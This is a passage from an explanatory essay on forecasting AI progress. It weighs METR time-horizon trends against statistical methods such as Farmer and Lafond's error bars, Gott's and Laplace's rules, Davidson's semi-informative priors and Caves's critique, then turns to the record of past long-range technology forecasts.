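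METR soon measured AIs well above the estimated ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper. METR's running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly five times the ceiling. METR had since moved to a new version of its task set, so the readings are not strictly comparable. But for the curve to be right, that change would have to account for most of a fivefold gap, which is hard to believe. So ability on METR's tasks did not pass its inflection point in June 2025.

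People who extended the trend also got the number wrong. Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought these figures were much too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of ability had sped up around the time the first reasoning AIs appeared in 2024. A forecaster who asks only when a trend will flatten misses the possibility that it will speed up.

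The later readings are consistent with many other ceilings. If the ceiling were 60 hours, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would have reached a fifth of it, so by the formula above the matching exponential would stand at 15 hours. Nobody can distinguish 12 hours from 15 when the interval around the reading runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer readings don't help, because METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are so far apart that they fit both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration.

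The readings from early 2026 can't test the two-part model, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. This is only weak evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, because a logistic curve still climbs steeply just after its inflection point, and METR's team warns that AIs are getting harder to measure.

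It is also unclear how far the growth extends beyond tasks that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark trend with figures that AI companies have published about their own research. He found that AIs succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

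Measuring the horizon at 80% success makes agents look less capable than measuring it at 50% would. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's research is therefore probably around two hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. OpenAI chose and measured these tasks itself, and results varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished AIs.

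Naam's comparison matters more for the growth rate than for the present level. Even a hundredfold gap between benchmark and workplace is only about seven doublings. That is a delay of a little over two years if horizons at work double every four months, but seven years if they double once a year, and during those seven years an employer can learn very little from the benchmark.

### Trends that bent and trends that did not

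Forecasters in other fields have often predicted too early that a trend would slow. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. Edition after edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that annual additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations demographers projected that the decline in birth rates in some countries would soon slow down, but it continued at its old pace.

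Both groups were right that the trend could not last. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, and South Korea's may recently have stopped falling, according to Astral Codex Ten. But forecasters can know that a limit exists without knowing when the trend will end. Both groups also learned too little from their errors. A forecaster who wrongly expects a slowdown this year, then expects one next year for the same reason, should start to doubt that reason. When several solar forecasts in a row miss in the same direction, the method itself may be at fault.

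Airspeed records, by contrast, rose for decades and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. They had risen as engineers replaced propellers with jets and then with faster kinds of jet, each of which improved until it neared its limits. The essay attributes the stop partly to the limits of the last type of engine and partly to a lack of economic or political will to develop a better one. It gives no source for the engineering explanation, which it presents only as the author's understanding. The lack of will would be enough to stop a record by itself. Anyone who had extended the curve through the propeller and jet ages would have assumed, without noticing, that somebody would keep paying for the next kind of engine.

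The essay uses its examples to argue that people should stop expecting AI progress to flatten at any moment. It places the paper by Ge and colleagues first among the mistaken forecasts, which is a little unfair because they said they were offering an alternative, not a prediction. More importantly, anyone who looks for slowdowns announced too early, or for exponentials extended too far, will find them. A handful of chosen cases shows that people make both errors. To learn how often a trend continues, and how far it strays, a forecaster needs many trends selected before anyone checked whether the forecasts succeeded.

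### A trend forecast with a margin of error

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles yearly cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because the data existed. They include transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, dozens of chemicals, milk and Japanese beer.

Their method works with the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes. Each year the log cost changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. This is called a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules by 10%, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

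To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue. She can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate. After τ years they contribute a variance of K²τ.
- The estimated trend differs from the true one. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m.

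The past shocks that distort the estimated trend are independent of the future ones, so the variances add up:

Forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a technology's log cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over the last 20 yearly changes, with volatility K = 0.15. Farmer and Lafond found the same drift and volatility for solar modules, though over a longer record. Over the next ten years, the median log change is 10 × −0.10 = −1. Since e^(−1) is 0.37, the median forecast is 37% of today's cost.

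The term in brackets is 10 + 100/20 = 15, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √15, or 0.58. The 95% range extends 2.09 standard deviations to either side. This multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, and replaces the usual 1.96 because K is itself estimated from 20 changes. The range of log changes is therefore −2.22 to +0.22, which puts the technology's cost in ten years between 11% and 124% of today's.

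That range is wide for a technology with two decades of fairly steady progress. The cost has about a 5% chance of being higher than today's. With the same K but only five past changes, the range would run from 4% to 360%.

The second term of the formula exceeds the first when τ is greater than m, meaning that the forecast covers a longer period than the record. Beyond that point, the main source of error is the forecaster's inaccurate estimate of the trend, and the error grows almost in proportion to the length of the forecast. METR's series goes back about seven years. If AI horizons behaved like these costs, which nobody has shown, a forecast for the late 2030s would depend mostly on an average growth rate that forecasters cannot estimate accurately from seven years of data.

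To test the method, Farmer and Lafond picked a past year, used only the five yearly changes before it, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the number of years ahead in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The cause is that shocks tend to carry over, so a year of unusually slow progress often precedes another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for this carryover and found that 0.63 matched the errors well. The data were very strong evidence against the simple formula, which amounts to θ = 0. With the correction, the range in the example widens from 11–124% to about 7–188%, and the chance of a higher cost in ten years rises from about 5% to about 11%. The simple formula is good for understanding where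 the uncertainty comes from, but a forecaster with money at stake should use the corrected one.

The test has weaknesses, and some of them make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the same errors that they then used to judge the model, although there was no guarantee that one value would fit all 20 forecast distances. They also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. The error bars therefore apply to technologies that, in hindsight, did improve, and they understate the uncertainty about a young technology that might stop improving. Beyond 11 years, progress also seemed to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to check.

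The test still accounts for the sceptic's objection that a trend might reverse at any time, because several of the 53 remaining technologies changed course during the period and the measured errors include those breaks. The breaks were not frequent or large enough to make extrapolation useless. Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected formula to 33 yearly changes in solar module prices up to 2013. They forecast that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that it would be as high in 2030 as in 2013. This forecast is much more useful than saying "solar will keep getting cheaper" or "all exponentials end".

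They also found that technologies that improve faster improve more erratically, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, which is a reason to put wide margins on forecasts for AI. But they tested their formula on costs, in units such as dollars per watt that keep their meaning. It doesn't allow for a benchmark that stops measuring what people care about.

### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

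Someone who knows what drives a trend can sometimes predict its limit long before growth slows. Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people in an isolated town of 10,000, and cases double every week. The case counts show almost no sign of a limit, because only 1% of the town has been infected. But the town's population is small enough that cases can double fewer than seven more times. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about epidemics and notes that knowledge of AI is patchier. Forecasters know what a data centre costs and how fast companies can build them. They don't know why AIs improve so regularly with scale, or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. For a trend that nobody understands at all, the essay defaults to what it calls Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

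In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolating from past data is often the best way to predict how fast AIs will improve at tasks they can already do a little. For tasks they can't do at all, he thinks a forecaster should start instead from how hard the task is, meaning how much computation and data it needs and how easily a developer can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

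His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble the AI of the day. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, but within a few years AIs were learning tasks that nobody could spell out. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, which seemed central by 2025.

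Erdil thinks that the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks (weighted by wages) that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting costs on these tasks by about 15% gives the 0.7% gain. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for slightly better versions of the AIs of 2024, but it leaves out everything that AIs could not yet do, where he expects most of the economic gain to come from.

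Erdil uses the human brain as proof that these missing abilities are possible, and as a rough guide to what they require. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers can already match that, and for most tasks they can match the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from physics. Developers have used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He assumes that the amount they need is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between their present total and 10⁴⁵, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth covers three of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough method by 2030. He halves this to 10% in case the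 model is wrong, then says the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

The 20% figure is much weaker than the argument that leads to it. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, the same calculation would give 30%, and if developers had used only 10²⁶ operations so far, it would give 16%. No evidence supports spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. Doing so expresses ignorance, and like other such methods, its answer depends on where the forecaster draws the boundaries. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about comparisons with the brain apply here too. Still, people do these tasks with modest resources, so an AI's failure at them today is poor evidence that machines will fail at them in ten years.

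METR's November update contains a good example of such a task. Its staff asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability and, according to Newsroom America, found none of the results useful. Extending a trend does not help here, because a trend fitted only to zeros predicts more zeros. Knowing how companies train AIs helps somewhat more. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which an AI makes many attempts and a program rewards the ones that succeed. This is harder to do when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. A forecast about judgement therefore depends on whether developers find an easy way to tell good judgement from bad, and METR's chart provides no evidence about whether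 they will.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough recent study of the mechanism, based on internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary on a Spanish-language news site, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its AIs on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If that is right, AI is now speeding up its own development, which is a reason to expect faster progress than the old trend implies. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find instead that faster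 growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that might stop progress over the following 12 months, and saw no major ones. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

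## Estimating from elapsed time when no model is available

A forecaster who doesn't trust any explanation of what drives a trend still knows how long it has lasted. At the end of his essay on sigmoids, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law to AI and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years. His figure comes from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993.

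### Gott's rule

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Nothing tied his visit to any particular stage of the Wall's history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and it would stand for 24 more years. If he was at the end, three quarters was over and it had two years and eight months left. The Wall came down twenty years later, within his range.

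The general derivation is just as short. Let F be the fraction of a thing's life that has already passed when someone observes it. If the observer arrives at a random moment, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that F is at most x is simply x. Something of age T will last at least t longer if its total life is at least T + t, which means that F is at most T/(T + t). Therefore:

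P(at least t longer) = T / (T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life is the present age. The chance of lasting at least a further 39 times the present age is 1/40, and the chance of lasting at least a further 1/39 of it is 39/40. Gott's 95% range for the remaining life therefore runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age.

Alexander illustrates the idea on Astral Codex Ten with a walker who passes two geysers and knows nothing about geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. By Gott's rule, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million for the first geyser and 86% for the second, which matches most people's intuition.

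He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The rule gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, so the chance of it ending sooner is 2/9, or 22%. He doesn't mention that the rule's 95% range for the trend's remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. That range is too wide to be much help to an investor choosing between a data centre and a bond.

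He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. Under the rule, the chance that the trend is still going in years 1,000 to 2,000 adds almost five years to the mean, the chance that it is still going in years 2,000 to 4,000 adds almost five more, and each further doubling adds about the same.

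Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that "Lindy's law" covers two incompatible rules, so a forecaster who cites it has to say which one she means. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot wrote that a career will continue "on the average" for as long as it already has. If that average is a mean, the chance of lasting at least t longer is the square of Gott's figure. The AI trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of less than three years.

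### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem by counting trials. In his problem, someone draws a ball n times from an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, puts it back each time, and always gets white. Laplace assumed that before the first draw every proportion of black balls is equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then 1/(n + 2), which is the fraction of black balls the person would have seen if they had also drawn one black ball and one more white one.

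To find the chance of a black ball somewhere in the next m draws, first multiply the chances of avoiding one:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one black ball is what remains, m/(n + m + 1).

For AI, each draw is a year of research and a black ball is human-level AI. I assume that nobody has built it yet, although a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would disagree. Historians usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 70 years without success and a 10/81, or 12%, chance of success in the next ten years. Another forecaster might start in 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the present wave of research. That gives only 14 years without success, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%.

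These two forecasters can agree about every event in the history of AI but disagree about which years count as attempts at the same thing. Starting in 2012 is defensible, since programs that researchers wrote by hand in the 1960s may be poor evidence of what neural networks can do. But the forecaster who starts there discards 56 years of failure, so her answer depends much more on Laplace's opening assumption, which includes a 50% chance of success in the first year. If she had used the rule in 2012, it would have given her a 91% chance of human-level AI by 2022, a forecast nobody had evidence for. When changing the start date can move a forecast from 12% to 40%, the record of failures contains too little evidence to outweigh the assumption.

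### Choosing a more sensible starting point

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to correct this for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder interested in AI risk. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much AI research was done each year and that AGI had not arrived. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule would have led that person to estimate a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the rule ignores how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year.

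He let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). (This keeps Laplace's single imaginary success and changes the number of imaginary failures.) The chance of success within m years becomes m/(N + n + m − 1), and setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Applied to the next ten years from 2026, the formula gives:

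| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date now matters much less. Someone who expected from the beginning that the problem would be very hard isn't surprised by 14 years of failure, or even 70, so she has little reason to revise her estimate.

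The choice of N now matters a great deal instead, but a forecaster can at least look for evidence about it. Davidson used several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He lowered the estimate this list suggested to about 1/300 because the list left out failures. About one in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is solved each year. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

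He also questioned whether a year is the right unit. Many more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far more computing power, so one recent year may be equivalent to many early ones. With a first-trial probability based on 1/300 a year, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted years. Comparable central estimates were 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. His overall estimate was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

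Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away, and this holds fairly well across all these choices. In his framework, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must rely mainly on the belief, held before research began, that the task would take centuries. A sceptic may hold that belief, but has to defend it with something other than the decades of failure.

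The framework assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* quotes a commenter who objects that technology improves, so the chance should rise over time. Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic. He compared his results with those of models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. In the models with steps, the forecaster doesn't know how many are left, so there may be only one.

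A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation never sees what AIs can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because AIs were then so far from AGI. Since then, AIs have gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. The framework also omits this progress, which is evidence for higher figures.

### Removing the choice of unit

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the length of a trial, even if the start date stays the same. For the first ten years of AI research, it gives a 99% chance of success if a trial is one month, 91% if it is one year and 83% if it is two years. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One counts a single quiet decade and puts the chance of another quiet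 decade at 2/3. The other counts ten quiet years and gets 11/21, or 52%. With shorter and shorter trials, the answer approaches 50%.

Sevilla and Erdil treat time as continuous. They look for a starting belief about how often earthquakes happen that stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. When the record contains no earthquakes, this belief alone gives no usable answer, so they add one imaginary earthquake. After T years without an earthquake, the chance of at least t more such years is then T/(T + t).

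This is Gott's rule, derived without a traveller who arrives at a random moment. Ord reaches nearly the same formula in a third way, by assuming that a process has a constant but unknown yearly risk of ending, with every risk up to some maximum equally likely. The longer the process survives, the less plausible the high risks become. So a forecaster can rationally expect a longer future for something old even if age has not made it sturdier.

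The time-invariant rule's estimates still depend on the chosen start date. It gives a 12.5% chance of human-level AI within ten years counting from 1956 and a 42% chance counting from 2012, a slightly wider gap than under the original rule. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait, or when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period, and recommend approaches like Davidson's if relevant background information is available.

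Their example of earthquakes in Chile shows that forecasters who start from different assumptions reach similar estimates once enough events are on record. They estimate the chance of a quake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. Based on only the last three such quakes, their rule gives 62% and Laplace's rule gives 76%. Based on the fourteen since 1906, the figures are 56% and 60%. Estimates for human-level AI can't converge this way, because a first-ever event has no predecessors to count.

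### Why progress can continue while the milestone stays missing

Elapsed time seems to support both enthusiasts and sceptics about AI. The trend has lasted seven years, so Gott's rule gives a 78% chance that it will last at least two more. The field has gone 70 years without human-level AI, so the same rule gives an 88% chance that it will go at least ten more.

The 78% and the 88% can both be right, because the first is about how long AIs will go on improving at their present rate and the second is about when they will pass a particular point. AIs could keep improving at that rate for a long time without reaching the point if it is far enough away.

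The two figures conflict when someone adds an estimate of the distance. Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons need twelve more doublings to reach human-level AI. At four months per doubling, that takes four years, and Gott's rule gives the trend a 64% chance of lasting that long. Counting failures since 1956 gives only a 5% chance of human-level AI within four years, so she can't accept both figures. The 64% is the better starting point for her because it can be combined with her estimate of the distance, which the count of failures leaves out. If she thought the distance was sixty doublings, which would take twenty years, the trend's chance of lasting long enough would be 26%.

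So most of the disagreement is about how far away the milestone is, and elapsed time provides no information about that. The time horizon provides little, because it is only loosely tied to work outside METR's tasks. An enthusiast who quotes the 78% still has to argue that the trend leads to a particular outcome.

### Caves's case against Gott

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule has almost no predictive value in most cases where people use it. In one of his counterexamples, a stranger learns that a woman is celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In another counterexample, a prisoner wakes up beside a timer that will release poison gas 30 minutes after being set, and it shows that 20 minutes have passed. He knows he has exactly ten minutes left, but the rule gives him a two in three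 chance of at least ten more.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a second paper on the subject, explains where the derivation goes wrong. At a baseball game, about half of the crowd are in the first half of their lives. That is true and uninteresting. It doesn't follow that the 60-year-old in the next seat has a 50% chance of living to 120. The random-moment argument holds for someone drawn from the crowd whose age nobody knows. Once a forecaster learns the age, she should go back to whatever she believed about lifespans beforehand, strike out the ones that are now too short, and rescale the rest:

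P(at least t longer) = S(T + t) / S(T)

Let S(x) be the probability, judged in advance, that such a thing lasts at least x. The probability that it lasts another t, given that it has already lasted T, is then S(T + t)/S(T). This equals Gott's T/(T + t) at every age only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that doubling a lifespan always halves the chance of reaching it. A forecaster who applies Gott's rule to AI implicitly assumes that this holds for technological trends, although nobody believes it holds for people.

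In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Accepting would have earned Gott $3,000 on average if his rule were right. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a random dog from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won $6,000.

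Gott's rule did well in his own tests. He applied it to the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his paper appeared, and by 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. The ranges were also right for 94% of 313 world leaders. But Ord shows that this kind of success is nearly guaranteed. If someone estimates each person's remaining years as equal to their age, every year of their life, half of the estimates will be too high and half too low, even though the method is hopeless for toddlers and 90-year-olds. The rule's calibration over a mixed group therefore doesn't make it accurate for any member whose age is known.

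*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests whether doubling a technology's age predicts its total lifespan, using a single example, the wheeled huts from which people once entered the sea. Bathing machines lasted about 185 years, and doubling their age gave a total within 25% of the truth for only about a quarter of that time. Any technology would get the same score, whatever its lifespan, because doubling the age comes within 25% of the total exactly when the technology is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life. The test therefore measures how imprecise the rule is in general.

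Caves considers Gott's rule the best bet when a forecaster can't identify any time scale for a process, but he argues that she usually can. The Chicago Cubs baseball team had not won the World Series since 1908, and in 2008 the rule implied about a 50% chance that they would go another 99 years without a title. If each of the league's 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the probability would be 3.5%. Players and owners change far more often than once a century, so there was little reason to expect the drought to last another century, and it ended in 2016.

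AI also has identifiable time scales. Building a data centre takes a few years, and a company that multiplies its spending every year will before long spend more than it earns. Alexander himself notes that people who study these limits expect AI developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. That estimate may be wrong, but it gives a much narrower range than nine weeks to 273 years.

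### People notice a trend when it is striking

The timing of Gott's visit to Berlin had nothing to do with the state of the Wall, but people look at a chart of AI progress because of what it shows, so the moment they look isn't random.

Suppose nobody would have charted the trend until it had lasted five years. Someone observing it after seven years could have arrived only during the last two, so Gott's formula should use two years instead of seven. This raises the chance that the trend ends within the next two years from 22% to 50%.

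A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* also points out that many more people are interested in the timing of AI near the end of the period before it arrives than at the start. If their number doubles at a steady rate until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks the question asks it during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen asker should expect AI soon. By the same argument, someone who has just heard of a fad is probably hearing of it near its peak. The bias therefore seems to favour an early end to whatever people are watching. Its size depends on how the audience would have grown in futures that nobody has seen, and I would not put a number on it.

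The blogger Freddie deBoer draws the opposite conclusion from the premise that we live at a random moment. He argues in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that expecting to live through a civilisation-altering change is an extraordinary claim. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years and may last at least 50,000 more, so a 100-year life covers about 1/3,000 of that time. Alexander, whom deBoer criticises, rejected this use of the principle in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, two years before he used similar reasoning about geysers.

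DeBoer's calculation treats all centuries alike, which is its weak point. Davidson dealt with the same problem when he considered counting failures to build AGI from 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time, so he also tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The 7,000 years before 1956 then amounted to only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance came out at about 3%, close to the 4% he got by starting in 1956.

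### Alexander's challenge to sceptics

Alexander ends his essay by challenging anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks them to present it, with figures for data centres and algorithms, and to explain where existing models go wrong. If they regard AI as a black box, he asks why they don't start from Lindy's law.

The challenge works against people who are sure that the trend is about to stop. Gott's rule gives odds of 7 to 2 against the trend ending within two years. To become 90% confident that it will end in that time, a sceptic needs evidence about 30 times as probable if it will as if it won't. The observation that all exponentials eventually flatten doesn't help, because it is equally true in both cases.

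Most sceptics could accept the rule without giving up much. It implies an even chance that the trend will end by 2033, and only a one in three chance that it will last until 2040. Someone who doubts that AI will reach a distant milestone at the present pace can agree with both figures. Alexander's challenge concerns a level on the chart, but his rule only estimates how long the trend will last. To connect the two, he needs to estimate how long the trend would take to reach that level, which means no longer treating AI as a black box.

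When we don't know what drives a trend, it is also unclear when to start counting. Alexander calls his choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Starting in 2017, his date for OpenAI's first GPT model, lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. But he also says the count should start when the trend last changed shape, which suggests a later date, because Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024. Two years of steady growth since then give a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, because the rule doesn't distinguish between speeding up and slowing down.

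A forecaster may also know something about a trend without having a full model of it. A sceptic may know only that each year of growth costs more than the last, and conclude that the trend becomes more likely to stop as time passes. Ord considers the case where the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age but its scale is unknown. The chance of lasting at least t longer is then roughly the square of Gott's figure, which gives a 40% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. This one plausible belief nearly doubles Gott's estimate of that risk, though it is far less than the model that Alexander demands. A forecaster could also use the record of other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, and check how often their trends broke.

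A forecaster can also rule out some probabilities without settling on one. In 2013 MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. At the time, Gott's rule, counting from 1956, gave 34% for the first and 36% for the second, both well below 70%. Counting from 2012, it gave 97% for arrival within 30 years, well above the limit. Checking the rule against modest limits like these would have shown a forecaster that one year of history was too little to use.

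Alexander's demand for reasons applies to optimists as well. Someone who treats AI as a black box but is 90% sure that the trend will last until 2040 has raised the rule's odds from 1:2 to 9:1. Justifying that takes evidence 18 times as probable if the trend lasts as if it doesn't. The seven years of steady growth can't be that evidence, because the rule's odds are already based on them.

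## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

A forecaster who departs from a simple rule like Gott's is relying on a model or her own judgement, and the record of earlier forecasts gives some indication of how far she should trust it. Most arguments about that record rest on a few chosen anecdotes, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. Studies that grade a whole set of forecasts, including the dull ones, provide better evidence. Few such studies exist, partly because anyone who designs a proper test has to wait at least ten years for the result.

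### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently score each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). About 45% of the items averaged 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate.

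Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, re-examined Kahn and Wiener's list for Open Philanthropy. He thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that he didn't regrade the items, and looked at how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but also that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, helps clarify what they meant. They would have bet on these at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means at most five to one, or a probability of 83%. They must therefore have thought the items on the first list were more likely than that.

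Muehlhauser concludes that earlier long-range technology forecasts were hugely overconfident. If 45 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 90% chance has an average log score of 1.31, against 0.69 for one who gave each a 50% chance (lower is better).

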